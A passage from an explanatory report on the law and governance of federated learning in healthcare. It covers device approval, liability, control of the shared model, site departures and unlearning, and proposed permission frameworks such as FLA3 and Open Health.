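Federated learning makes it easy to retrain a model as new data arrive, but regulators approve a particular version. In the EU, a significant change to a device's design can require a new review by the notified body. The AI Act allows some flexibility, because changes that the provider planned in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them.

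A federation could propose to retrain once a year with up to five new hospitals and to release a new version only if it still detects 90 per cent of cases at every site. Extending the model from adults to children would then need a new review. The simplest solution is to freeze the model after training, but a frozen model loses accuracy as patients and equipment change.

Local adjustment is harder to fit into these rules. If all 38 RACOON hospitals combined the federated model with their own local models, there would be 38 versions to regulate. A hospital that changes an approved device enough to affect its safety or performance can take on the manufacturer's duties, and a hospital that makes a substantial modification can become a provider under the AI Act. Most hospitals that joined a federation to get help with AI would not want either role.

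If a model misses a tumour and the patient is harmed, the patient could sue the hospital or doctor for negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which might protect a research group that publishes its model.

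It is less clear whether a hospital that supplied badly labelled scans would share the liability. The directive also covers makers of defective components, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat a site's updates as one. Proving that one hospital caused the error would also be difficult after hundreds of rounds of averaging. Negligence claims remain under national law because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. In the United States, they fall mainly under state law.

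### How uncertainty stops a project

Separating the clear prohibitions from the open questions shows how much of the difficulty comes from the latter.

| Subject | What the law forbids | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Local training in the EU | Using health records without a legal ground and an Article 9 exception | Which exceptions and approvals each country accepts |
| Model parameters | Handling personal data as if the GDPR did not apply | Whether a particular update or model contains personal data |
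| Joint projects | Leaving joint controllers' duties undivided | Whether a party that only runs the server is a controller |
| EHDS environments | Downloading personal data | Whether updates can leave after every round |
| US data | Selling bulk health data to buyers in the listed countries | Whether access to updates counts as access to the data |
| Clinical use in the EU | Marketing a medical device without meeting the device rules | Whether partner hospitals can share the exemption for in-house devices |

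A hospital's lawyer has to act on the right-hand column without waiting for a court to rule. If the lawyer approves a project that a regulator later finds unlawful, the hospital could be fined up to €20 million, or 4 per cent of turnover if that is higher. If the lawyer refuses, the hospital loses a research project, and the patients who might have benefited will not know. A careful lawyer may therefore refuse a project that is probably legal. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a legal and technical guide, reports the criticism that ambiguities in the GDPR make it hard even for people acting in good faith to know how to comply.

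The risk that at least one site will fail to get legal approval in time grows with the number of sites. If each of ten hospitals has a 90 per cent chance of getting approval before the grant runs out, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten get it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to 11 per cent. A federation can often go ahead with fewer sites, but it may lose the hospital whose patients it most needs. Several of the experts interviewed by Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani said that legal and administrative bottlenecks had kept sites from joining, though they gave no numbers.

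### The argument that good contracts are enough

Some specialists think that existing law gives hospitals what they need. The GDPR requires joint controllers to make an arrangement, and the stroke registries and the Italian biobank have shown that institutions can write one. RACOON's partners signed contracts and trained their model. Fröhlich and colleagues report that IDERHA, a European health data project, developed and successfully piloted a governance model that other research projects have adopted. One expert told Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani that a consortium agreement and a study protocol can be enough for small, closed groups.

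Brauneck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds. They argue that federated learning satisfies the GDPR if hospitals combine it with differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that includes secure aggregation. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim, because they acknowledge that they knew of no court decisions on the subject, and some of the publications they reviewed doubt that these techniques are sufficient. Hospitals also need a legal ground for using the records, which encryption cannot provide. The UK's RTAU claims only that combining federated learning with other privacy techniques helps an organisation meet its duty to build data protection into the design.

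The case for contracts is strong at the research stage, since several real federations in the EU have trained models under current law, though these examples leave out any projects that lawyers blocked. Contracts can divide work and costs between the partners, but they cannot make personal data anonymous, take away a patient's right to sue, or replace device approval. To show that contracts are enough for routine clinical use, a federation would have to take a shared model through certification with a named manufacturer and an agreed plan for updates. None of the federations described here has reported doing so.

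## Who controls the shared model and answers for it

Data protection and device law assign some duties in a federation, but the partners have to decide who controls the model they produce. Someone has to store its saved versions, decide whether a new hospital may join, and investigate harmful predictions. If the partners never settle this, control tends to fall to whoever runs the server, because that party holds most of the files. *Governance*, a guide from Biomedical Data Sciences at Hasselt University in Belgium, defines governance in a federation as "who can do what with which data and models". The definition covers how long partners keep a model and whether they may reuse it, as well as access to patient data.

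### What a federation leaves behind

Patient records stay at the hospitals, but training produces many other files. The table lists these model artifacts and who usually holds them.

| Artifact | Who holds it | Who can copy it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The researchers, the coordinator and every site | All of them | It runs inside each hospital's network, so a bad change affects every site |
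| Starting model | Its developer, the coordinator and every site | All of them | Its licence may limit what the partners can do with the final model |
| Site updates | The site, and the coordinator unless secure aggregation hides them | The site, and a coordinator that can read them | They can reveal patient data, but they also record what each site contributed |
| Saved global versions | The coordinator, and any site that keeps them | The same parties | The partners need them to go back after an error |
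| Locally adapted versions | One hospital | That hospital | Staff may rely on a version that nobody else can test |
| Logs | The coordinator, and sometimes the sites | Whoever holds them | They show who approved and ran what |
| Test results | Each site, and the coordinator that collects them | Whoever receives them | They can expose a hospital where the model does badly |

The operator of a central server can hold nearly all the records of a shared model's training. FLIP's hub stores the training code, saved models and results, according to Garcia-Dias and colleagues, and it also receives each site's updates, patient counts, scores and run logs. A hospital has only its own files and the global model versions it kept, so it needs the operator's help to investigate an error two years later.

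Copies of the shared model can't easily be taken back. Every site normally receives a new global version in each round, so a hospital that takes part in 100 rounds could keep 100 versions. A contract can require the hospital to delete them, but the other partners have no practical way to check. *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) mentions watermarking, which hides a recognisable pattern in a model so that its owners can identify a stolen copy, though it does not prevent theft.

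The starting model can have far more parameters than the federation adds. In its iron deficiency project, the international research consortium BloodCounts! used DeepCBC, a model already trained on raw blood count data, to turn each patient's results into 256 numbers. The sites trained only a small classifier on those numbers, with 41,601 parameters, according to *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*. DeepCBC has roughly a thousand times as many, so the federation trained about 0.1 per cent of the finished tool's parameters. Even if the sites owned the classifier outright, they might be unable to use it without permission to run DeepCBC.

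### Decisions that need an owner

Control also means the right to make decisions. The partners need to assign at least six.

| Decision | Who has a good claim to make it | What can happen if nobody has clear authority |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a site | The existing members | The coordinator admits whoever suits its own plans |
| Approve a run | Each hospital, for its own records | Code runs under an approval meant for another study |
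| Release the model | All the sites that trained it | One member publishes it, and nobody can recall the copies |
| License it | The owners of the intellectual property | A buyer cannot tell whose permission it needs |
| Update it | Whoever answers for its safety, after tests at every site | Hospitals drift onto different versions |
| Withdraw it | Each hospital for its own patients, and one named party for all | A faulty version stays in use |

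Admitting new members can cause arguments about rewards. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, point out that accuracy levels off as members join, so early members may argue that latecomers deserve a smaller share. The FeTS brain tumour project shows how this could happen, since its interim model from 35 sites did about as well as the final one. A latecomer could reply that the model still needs testing on its own patients.

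Barbereau and colleagues describe the research and development agreements that partners in the EU can sign before they start. These cover who owns the intellectual property, who may use it, how to register and license it, and what happens to it if the agreement ends. Shared ownership can limit commercial use, because a company that wants the model may have to satisfy every owner.

They also observe that whoever starts a collaboration usually controls it, because the initiator chooses the structure that others join. The party with the server sets the schedule and the method of combining updates, which can affect the model's accuracy and bias. Their evidence comes from 15 experts in health, finance and energy, consulted through a conference workshop and follow-up interviews. This is informed opinion, but it is consistent with RACOON and EXAM, where the organisers chose the software before most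 hospitals had a say.

### When one hospital leaves

Suppose six hospitals agree to train for 100 rounds with equal weights, and one leaves after round 40. From round 41, the server averages five updates instead of six. But the remaining hospitals continue from the round-40 model, which the sixth helped train, so its earlier updates still influence every later version.

The partners have four options. The table shows how much training each one takes in hospital-rounds (one hospital training for one round). The six hospitals have already completed 240 hospital-rounds.

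| Option | Hospital-rounds still needed | What happens to the sixth hospital's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and continue | 300 | It remains, though further training may weaken it |
| Return to an earlier version, such as round 29 | 355 | Only its contributions after round 29 disappear |
| Retrain from the start without it | 500 | It disappears completely |
| Remove its influence approximately | 300, plus the correction | It shrinks by an uncertain amount |

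If a hospital took part from the beginning, only the starting model is free of its influence, and going back to that model means retraining. But returning to an earlier version is useful when the problem began at a known point. If the sixth hospital had mislabelled its scans from round 30 onward, the others could return to round 29 and lose only 11 rounds.

Retraining takes 200 more hospital-rounds than continuing. If the partners wait until the model is finished to decide, retraining takes 500 more hospital-rounds, while continuing takes none. At the pace of FLIP's run between the UK and Thailand, 100 rounds would take about 21 hours, so computing may be the smaller part of the work. The hospitals would also have to bring back their staff, repeat the tests and perhaps seek approval for a new version of a medical device.

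Approximate removal, also called federated unlearning, tries to avoid this burden. The simplest method subtracts the departed hospital's recorded updates from the model, but this can go wrong even with a single parameter. Suppose the parameter's best value is 0.4 for the records of each of the five remaining hospitals and 1.0 for those of the departed one. The model starts at 0, and in each round every hospital moves its copy a tenth of the way towards its own best value.

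| Version | Value of the parameter |
|---|---|
| Round 40, trained by six hospitals | 0.493 |
| Round 100, after the other five continued | 0.400 |
| Round 100, retrained from the start by the five | 0.400 |
| Round 100, minus the sixth hospital's recorded updates | −0.015 |

The sixth hospital's updates add up to 0.415, but subtracting them from the shared model gives the wrong answer. Over many rounds, the other hospitals' updates had brought the value back down, and those corrections stay in the model.

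In this example, continuing to train worked best because only one value best fits the five hospitals' records. A neural network can fit the same records with many different sets of parameters, so traces of the departed hospital's patients may remain after further training. Some unlearning methods are more careful than subtraction, but the clearest test of any of them is a comparison with a retrained model, which requires the retraining that the method was meant to avoid.

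Unlearning may also need files that a privacy-conscious federation does not keep. Under secure aggregation, the server never sees any single hospital's updates, so it cannot subtract them. Without secure aggregation, the server could store all 540 updates from this case. Malpetti and colleagues put the largest updates at about 150 megabytes, so all 540 would fit in 81 gigabytes. However, anyone who gained access to the stored updates might be able to infer what was in the training data. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, report that an attacker with a single participant's update could tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether a particular record was in its training data.

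A hospital's departure can reveal information even with secure aggregation. While all six hospitals take part, an attacker might discover that one of them trained on a certain record, but not which one. If one hospital leaves after round 40 and signs of that record then vanish from the combined update, the attacker can guess that the record came from that hospital. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting members join or leave only in groups. That would be difficult with six hospitals, since a group of two is a third of the federation.

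The choice between the four options should depend on why the hospital left. If its budget ran out, the other members have a good case for keeping a model that it willingly helped to train. If its data were faulty, whoever is responsible for the model's safety should be able to order the members to go back to an earlier version or retrain, even if they object to the cost. If the hospital used the records unlawfully, a regulator may overrule all the members. When individual patients withdraw consent, Malpetti and colleagues expect partners to remove their records from future analyses, so finished models would stay unchanged. Without a written rule, whoever holds the saved versions of the model decides what happens to it.

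The departed hospital also has a stake in the decision because it may still have the round-40 model and want to use it. If the remaining hospitals later find a fault in that model, someone needs to be responsible for warning the departed hospital.

### The Federation Agreement

Boutros and colleagues recommend settling these questions before training, in a written Federation Agreement with four clauses:

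1. The partners allocate roles under data protection law, as joint controllers or as controller and processor. In the six-hospital case, this determines who answers patients' questions after one hospital has gone.
2. They sort code, descriptions of the data and model artifacts into open, registered and controlled access. Anyone might download the training code, for example, while saved global versions would need specific approval.
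3. They set up an office that handles access requests, modelled on a data access committee, and give it a deadline. If six hospitals considered a request one after another and took four weeks each, the applicant would wait 24 weeks.
4. They write down what happens when a patient withdraws consent, when an institution leaves and when the model causes an incident.

Boutros and colleagues add a response plan for data breaches and for poisoning, in which someone corrupts the model through the updates. The plan would define when to restore an earlier version of the model or attempt unlearning, and the partners would test the restoration in advance. They also suggest an audit that compares the model's performance across sites and patient groups, with averaging stopped if the gaps exceed a limit. The audit would identify a hospital that supplies rare cases but gets poor results from the model.

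These clauses list subjects to settle, but most of the hard choices remain. In the case above, the partners would follow the fourth clause by writing a rule for departures, but the clause does not settle whether the five can keep the model. Boutros and colleagues ask what rights and obligations survive a site's exit, and leave the answer to each federation. They say that legal agreements should deal with intellectual property, but none of the four clauses covers it or specifies who must investigate a reported incident. The tips give no cost estimates for unlearning or retraining, so partners would have to make their own.

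Malpetti and colleagues favour the more familiar agreements that hospitals sign for multicentre clinical trials. A European pilot study used such agreements for a joint analysis, with all the hospitals as joint controllers. Hospital lawyers already know how these contracts divide responsibilities and deal with outside companies, which could save months. Malpetti and colleagues argue that federated learning changes little about ownership because it is only a technical method. That seems right, but a trial ends with a published result, while a federation leaves every partner with a working copy of a tool that may need correcting. A trial contract would therefore need something like the fourth clause added.

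### MELLODDY: a model that nobody holds in full

MELLODDY, an EU-funded project, built some of its rules into the design of the model. Ten competing drug companies trained it together for three years on the results of laboratory tests of small molecules. Most of these results were trade secrets, and a rival could learn what a company was working on even from its choice of molecules.

The model had two parts. The companies jointly trained a "trunk", which turns a description of a molecule into a set of numbers. Each company also trained a private "head", which uses those numbers to predict the results of its own laboratory tests. Each company's finished model combined the shared trunk with its own head, so no other company could use it, and the coordinator never had a complete model. Companies that bought the same safety tests from outside laboratories could also share an extra head for those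 tests.

The central server could not read the trunk either. With ordinary secure aggregation, the server can still read the total, which was 4,400 in the earlier three-hospital example. MELLODDY added another mask that only the participants knew. If each hospital had added a secret 1,000, the server would have computed a total of 7,400, and the hospitals would have subtracted 3,000 afterwards.

Control over the software was also divided. An outside firm audited the platform, and security experts at each company reviewed the findings. From then on, at least three companies had to review every change to the code before it went live. Each company ran its own cloud account, while the technology company Owkin ran the central account used for training.

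Dividing control slowed the work because engineers could not log in to a partner's account to fix a fault and had to guide that company's own contact through the repair. One company's mistake could also mean extra work for all the others. Computing in the third year cost US$1.189 million.

All ten companies gained slightly from the federated model. Oldenhof and colleagues found that it typically closed 4 per cent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score when sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2 per cent when estimating the strength of an effect. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own scores on the sorting task between 0.6 and 0.8, so a company that started at 0.70 would have reached about 0.71. The companies still planned to use the models, and five firms are now running a pilot called FAITE for drugs such as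 antibodies, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

Hospitals could use private heads to adapt a shared model to their own patients, but this design does little to help them answer for errors. If a drug company's model is wrong, the company wastes a laboratory test long before any patient takes the drug. But a hospital's private head could affect a diagnosis, and nobody outside that hospital could check that head. Secure aggregation also hid how much each company had contributed, so the partners would find it difficult to divide the income if they sold the model.

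### FLA3: checking permission in every round

Most federated learning software checks permissions when a site first joins. If a hospital's ethics approval expires during a study, its computer can keep training, and the whole study may break the rules. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues built a platform called FLA3 for BloodCounts! to prevent this (*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, 2026).

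FLA3 treats each study as a separate federation with its own members and end date. When a hospital asks to do something at time $t$, the server allows it only if the hospital is a member of the study, its role permits the action, and

$$t < \min(T_{\text{study}},\, T_{\text{member}}),$$

where $T_{\text{study}}$ and $T_{\text{member}}$ are the times at which the study and the hospital's membership expire. A participant may train and test the model, while an observer may only test it. The server checks these conditions when a hospital's machine connects, when it joins the study and again before each round of averaging. If any information is missing, the server refuses. It also writes each decision to a log with a digital signature, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes.

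In the six-hospital case, the partners could end the sixth hospital's membership after round 40, and the server would reject it in round 41. They could also make the hospital an observer so it could keep testing the model on its own patients. FLA3 would not remove what the hospital had already contributed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules with 47 prepared requests. Nineteen were designed to get around the checks, for example by leaving out information, and all 47 produced the expected result. The team installed FLA3 at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but was still waiting for approvals to train across them, so it measured accuracy in a simulated federation of 25 blood donation centres. The federated model and a model trained on pooled data both had an average AUROC of 0.872. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcing the rules does not reduce accuracy,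 which is unsurprising because the checks decide who takes part and do not alter the averaging.

The iron deficiency project later used FLA3 for real training between Amsterdam UMC and NHS Blood and Transplant. The platform blocked any attempt to send parameters outside the agreed period and logged the rule it had applied. The project team, which includes several of FLA3's developers, writes that neither institution could have taken part without such controls.

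| Training method | AUROC, Amsterdam | AUROC, NHS Blood and Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| FedAvg, weighted by number of records | 0.938 | 0.843 |
| FedMAP, a personalised method | 0.959 | 0.867 |

Amsterdam had about 1.4 times as many training records as the other site, so it had 58 per cent of the weight under FedAvg. With that weighting, both sites did worse than they would have alone. FedMAP gives more weight to a site whose model fits its own data well and stays close to the shared model, and it improved on local training at both sites. The differences are small, and the team did not test them for statistical significance. Still, the averaging rule determined whether joining was worthwhile, and FLA3 does not specify who chooses it.

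FLA3 also cannot stop an authorised hospital from sending harmful updates, because it checks who is asking and not what they send. People have to translate laws and approvals into rules by hand, and may make mistakes. The checks run on the central server, so hospitals still have to trust its operator.

### Why nobody can fully investigate an error

Suppose the finished model often misses strokes on scans from one type of scanner at hospital B. Staff there can examine the missed cases but not the other five hospitals' training data. The coordinator has the saved models and perhaps the updates, but no scans. Hospital D may have caused the problem by mislabelling scans from the same type of machine, but it has no reason to check. If the data were pooled, one team could examine all the scans.

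Boutros and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as a project moves from public test data to real records, because access rules limit what anyone can see. They recommend recording the version of the code and data behind every model, and sharing summary statistics that do not identify patients. These records would help hospital B ask each hospital better questions, such as how many scans came from that scanner and what share had a stroke label. If hospital D gave an unusual answer, hospital B would know to look at hospital D's data.

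Another method is to retrain the model six times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and see whose removal makes the error disappear. That would take 3,000 hospital-rounds, five times as many as the original training. An attacker could also compare the models trained with and without a hospital to learn about its patients.

Protecting privacy can make it harder to hold sites accountable for errors. A coordinator that keeps each hospital's updates can look for the one that introduced an error, but those updates can reveal patient information. Secure aggregation protects patients better by hiding the updates, but then nobody can trace the error from the server. MELLODDY's partners chose secrecy, which suited competitors working on early research. Hospitals that plan to use a model on patients have more reason to keep a way to trace errors, at least through test results from each site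 in each round.

An investigation by questionnaire also depends on every hospital cooperating. A hospital that left after round 40 of training may no longer have the staff or the exact dataset it used. The agreement should require every member to keep a copy of its training data for a fixed period, where the law allows, and to answer safety questions even after it leaves.

### A lead institution, a joint committee or a separate entity

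Someone has to have the duty to start such an investigation and the power to act on it. Three arrangements could provide this.

| | Lead institution | Joint committee | Separate legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One hospital, university or company | Representatives of all the members | Its own board |
| Who signs licences | The lead | Usually every member | The entity |
| Response to an urgent fault | Fast | Slow, unless one person can act alone | Fast |
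| Who answers for the model | The lead | The members together | The entity |
| Main weakness | The others depend on its interests and budget | Each member can leave the work to another | It needs its own money and staff |

The simplest choice is to put a lead institution in charge. Often one already is, because the institution that starts a project tends to run the server. In an industry version, Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets other companies use some of Lilly's models, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. Having a single lead gives users one place to report a fault. But a lead that also wants to sell or publish the model has a reason to play down the model's errors, and the other members may not have the files to prove them.

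A joint committee suits hospitals that regard one another as equals. Barbereau and colleagues found that the collaborative health projects they examined were usually consortia with shared ownership. A committee works well for decisions that aren't urgent, such as admitting a site or choosing the averaging rule. It works poorly when a model is dangerous, because six members can split three against three. The members can avoid this by letting one named person suspend the model immediately and asking the committee to confirm the decision later.

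A separate legal entity, such as a jointly owned company or non-profit, could hold the intellectual property, sign contracts, buy insurance and continue after a research grant ends. It could also become the manufacturer of the medical device. Barbereau and colleagues expect some federations to form joint ventures, especially to sell a model, but found none among the mature projects they examined. The cost could deter small hospitals. If the entity employed two people at €80,000 a year each, six hospitals splitting the cost equally would each pay almost €27,000 a year for salaries alone, before any revenue from the model.

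Creating a legal entity to run the shared model does not give that entity access to the hospitals' data. Like a lead institution or a committee, it could not investigate the model it answers for unless it had the right to demand checks at each hospital. That right matters more than the choice of legal form, and the partners have to write it into their agreement while all of them still want to join.

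## Proposed governance frameworks and how far they have been tested

Partners in a new federation can draw on published reviews of governance practice, a risk matrix for hospitals, and software that determines who may do what. Few of these proposals have been used in a real federation. The publications that present them do not show that they make a federation quicker to set up, cheaper to run or easier for hospitals to approve.

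### What the reviews found

Rebekah Eden of the Queensland Digital Health Centre and colleagues reviewed 39 studies to build what the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025) calls the first consolidated framework for governing federated learning in healthcare. Only seven of the studies dealt specifically with that subject. Most were about ordinary machine learning, and the review also included federated data networks, which run queries across institutions.

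The framework therefore rests largely on borrowed advice. This makes sense for tasks such as ethics approval and model auditing, which a hospital needs however a model was trained. But Eden and colleagues say that federated learning also needs closer coordination between institutions, better training for the staff who look after each site's data, more complex contracts, and answers to new ethical questions about developing a model in several places. Advice written for a project at one hospital is likely to be weakest on coordination and contracts, because such a project has no partners.

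*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* examined 38 studies from 2020 to 2024, of which 16 discussed governance. It divides governance mechanisms into procedural, relational and structural ones. For example, if six hospitals have trained a stroke model and one wants to reuse it to select patients for a drug trial, a procedural mechanism would be a rule that every new purpose needs ethics approval. A relational mechanism would be training local staff to explain the request to their ethics committee, and a structural one would be a board with the authority to settle the matter if one hospital objects.

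| Kind | What it settles | Mechanisms, with the number of studies that discussed each |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | How to do the work | Privacy protocols (12), ethics review (9), formal agreements (6), consent procedures (5) |
| Relational | How people work together | Involving clinicians, patients and ethicists (9), training (7), institutional support (6), building trust (5) |
| Structural | Who has which role | Oversight bodies (7), defined roles (6), audits (6), patient representation (2) |

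These figures are counts of discussions and proposals, so they don't show that any hospital used the mechanisms. The review included only studies that discussed ethics, and fewer than half of those mentioned governance, so the share across the whole literature is probably lower.

The studies gave little practical guidance, even on the common mechanisms. Nine mentioned ethics review but gave few details of how to carry it out. Few studies explained how to consult clinicians or patients during a project, and few offered plans for helping poorly resourced hospitals. Consent forms written for a single collection of data may not suit a model that keeps learning. None of the six studies on federations without a central server explained how members would settle disputes.

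Some of the review's figures appear inconsistent. It gives the number of papers read in full as both 268 and 302, and says both that two studies included patient representatives and that 25 per cent had some patient input. The broad pattern, that the papers contain much about privacy and little about who is responsible, doesn't depend on these figures.

### A risk matrix for academic medical centres

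*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed advice for hospitals. It draws on the first year of a prototype network funded by the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and on two general standards for managing AI risk. Five of its seven authors work at Oregon Health & Science University and the other two at NVIDIA, whose Flare software the paper uses as its example.

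Under this framework, the hospital's AI governance committee and its chief information security officer first rate the risk of the project's data and model. Identifiable records, genomic data and data on rare conditions count as high risk, while aggregated data, synthetic data and logs count as low risk. A model is high risk if it is complex, like a large language model, or directly affects patient care. Linear models and decision trees used for research or administration are low risk.

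The two ratings determine how much review the project gets.

| Data risk | Model risk | AI governance review | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, restricted access, and mandatory homomorphic encryption "and/or" differential privacy |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, restricted access |
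| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, resistance to attack | Restricted access, with extra scrutiny of people in senior roles |
| Low | Low | Expedited | Restricted access |

Both reviews run in parallel before training. The governance committee assesses the model again after training, and the hospital monitors it once it is in use.

### Two projects in the matrix

Suppose four hospitals want to train a language model on patients' genomic records to help doctors choose treatments. Both ratings are high, so the project needs the full review:

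1. The developers document what the model is for and show that its design works on public or simulated data.
2. They test whether it performs consistently at all four sites and treats patient groups fairly.
3. They measure how readily it memorises individual records, and specialists try to attack it in a simulation.
4. The security office vets the people in senior roles and checks what each may do.
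5. The hospitals add encryption, differential privacy or both.

Teams using differential privacy have to choose $\varepsilon$, which sets how much noise to add. Bottomly and colleagues suggest training first on similar public data and taking the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the model still works. If no acceptably small value works, the developers should reconsider the model, the need for sensitive records or the use of federated learning. The method is practical but can fail, because the best value can differ between datasets and sites.

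In NVIDIA's benchmarks, homomorphic encryption made training take 20 per cent longer and messages 15 times larger. A 150-megabyte update would become 2.25 gigabytes, so a site would send 225 gigabytes over 100 rounds instead of 15 gigabytes. The ethics review gives a much higher figure, 10 to 100 times the computation, and describes the technique as unworkable for large healthcare models. The two figures measure different things, but a hospital should test the overhead on its own model before promising encryption to a review committee.

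Under the matrix's "and/or" wording, a team could meet the requirement with encryption alone. Encryption doesn't stop the finished model from memorising patients' records, a particular danger with language models. Bottomly and colleagues call for both techniques in their example of a language model trained on health records and genomic data, and this is the safer reading of the matrix.

Suppose the same hospitals want a linear model that uses monthly fault-log totals to predict when scanners need servicing. The data are aggregated, the model is simple, and no treatment depends on it. Both ratings are low, so the project gets an expedited governance review and the usual access limits. Bottomly and colleagues do not say how many days an expedited review should take, so the time saved depends on the hospital.

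Projects between these extremes are harder to rate. The federation between Veterans Affairs and Boston Medical Center trained only 29 parameters, but its predictions could determine which cancer patients a social worker calls. The model's complexity is low risk, but its effect on care is arguably high risk, and the framework has no rule for combining the two ratings. For data, Bottomly and colleagues treat de-identified clinical records as low risk in one example but list data covered by the GDPR as high risk, so an American hospital and a European one could rate similar records differently in the same project.

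### Running another hospital's code

Flare has four main user roles. The project administrator sets up the network, organisation administrators manage each site's machines and permissions, leads run the research and submit training jobs, and members have fewer privileges. Bottomly and colleagues recommend giving everyone the least access their work requires. They consider a malicious insider unlikely and worry more about outside partners. The US rule on bulk health data is another reason to vet individuals.

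The roles conflict over "bring your own code", a setting that lets a lead send custom programs to run at other sites. It requires each site's administrators to let an outsider's program run next to patient records. Without it, the lead has to ask the administrators to install every change, so a correction to the training program could take weeks to reach every site.

The lead also takes a risk, because anyone who breaks into a participating site could copy confidential code or alter it to extract data or damage the model. Bottomly and colleagues describe this conflict but don't resolve it. They leave each site to set its own permissions, which its security officer and governance committee review.

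The real federation described in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* used a platform that required the partners to approve an algorithm by consensus before it ran at any site. This protects every hospital, but it also lets any hospital delay a correction. The more sites a federation has, the stronger the case for approving some types of change in advance, such as new training settings, and requiring consensus only for new programs.

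### Admitting new members under existing rules

A pilot usually has a fixed list of members, datasets and tasks. A lasting service has to handle changes to them, and each new hospital can require another contract, security review and technical connection. Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026), in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, argue that this helps explain why promising pilots don't become services. They propose agreeing in advance on rules for changing the federation.

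If a federation grows from six hospitals to ten, one at a time, and every existing member has to approve each newcomer, it needs 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30 approvals. If the members had agreed beforehand that one of them could sponsor a newcomer on standard terms, it would need only four approvals. The newcomers' lawyers would still have to read the terms, but the original members would not have to reopen their agreement.

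Fenoglio and colleagues built a system called Open Health to enforce such rules:

1. The member organisations approve a purpose and a set of rules for an activity.
2. Each participant receives a digital credential that lists what it may do, with which data or model, and for what purpose.
3. When a participant makes a request, it proves that the credential belongs to it.
4. A gatekeeper program compares the request with the credential and the current rules, and refuses if anything is missing or doesn't match.
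5. The program signs a record of the decision and the reason for it.

FLA3 runs a similar check before each training round. Open Health also treats contributing to a model and using it as separate rights, so a hospital can join on narrower terms than the founding members.

The researchers tested the system on a public set of bowel tissue images, divided between three simulated hospitals. Hospitals A and B were members, and hospital C was a sponsored contributor that could send updates but not use the model. The gatekeeper returned the expected result for all six types of request, including a refusal when hospital C tried to use the model. A separate test with an AI agent that had its own limited credential also went as expected.

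Adding hospital C raised the share of cancer-related images that the model recognised, averaged over two tissue types, from 50.2 to 67.4 per cent. The model improved because the researchers had given hospital C 90 per cent of the cancer-related images, so any method of letting it take part would probably have produced a similar gain. Fenoglio and colleagues treat accuracy as a secondary result and don't use it as evidence that the admission rules worked.

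Each check took about 1.2 milliseconds when requests were sent one at a time. Over the 200 rounds that EXAM needed, that would add about a quarter of a second per site. This is fast enough, but speed was not the main obstacle. The delays that partners report come from contracts, ethics committees and security reviews. The study does not cover how institutions reach agreements with each other, and it leaves for later evaluation the withdrawal of credentials, which a federation would need when a hospital leaves.

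The software can enforce unequal terms. Hospital C, for example, supplied most of the cancer-related images but got no right to use the model. A real hospital would probably refuse these terms unless the other members paid it or gave it something else of value.

### What has been tried in a real federation

| Proposal | Where its developers tried it | Reported effect on time, cost or approval |
|---|---|---|
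| Eden and colleagues' consolidated framework | Literature review only | None |
| Bottomly and colleagues' risk matrix | Two illustrative projects, informed by the NCI pilot | None |
| Fenoglio and colleagues' admission checks | Three simulated hospitals | 1.2 milliseconds per check; nothing on cost or hospital approval |
| FLA3's permission checks | Real training at two institutions | The team says neither could have joined without such controls; no times or costs |
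| Federation Agreement proposed by Boutros | No trial reported | None |
| Nordic-Baltic membership tiers | No trial reported | None |

Of the proposed frameworks, FLA3 has the strongest claim because it controlled real training on private data, but the only evidence that it secured approval is the project team's own account. A comparison of how hospitals responded to the same project with and without the controls would be more convincing.

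The NCI network could eventually provide a test of the risk matrix. NCI's *Federated Learning* reports that the institute first trained models with Oregon Health & Science University and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, then tested connections with three more cancer centres in 2025. In 2026 it is funding four centres to adapt MedGemma, a medical AI model, to match patients with clinical trials. The partners have been working on membership and transactional agreements, and their bylaws are still in progress. The network therefore began operating before its formal rules were complete, and NCI's account doesn't mention any project that was assessed with the matrix.

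In September 2026, NCI (2026) announced a talk on the network's deployment timelines, failures and governance, but the announcement gave no figures. According to the talk's abstract, published by NVIDIA, the gap between theoretical frameworks and real-world deployment "remains wide".

### Does more governance speed adoption?

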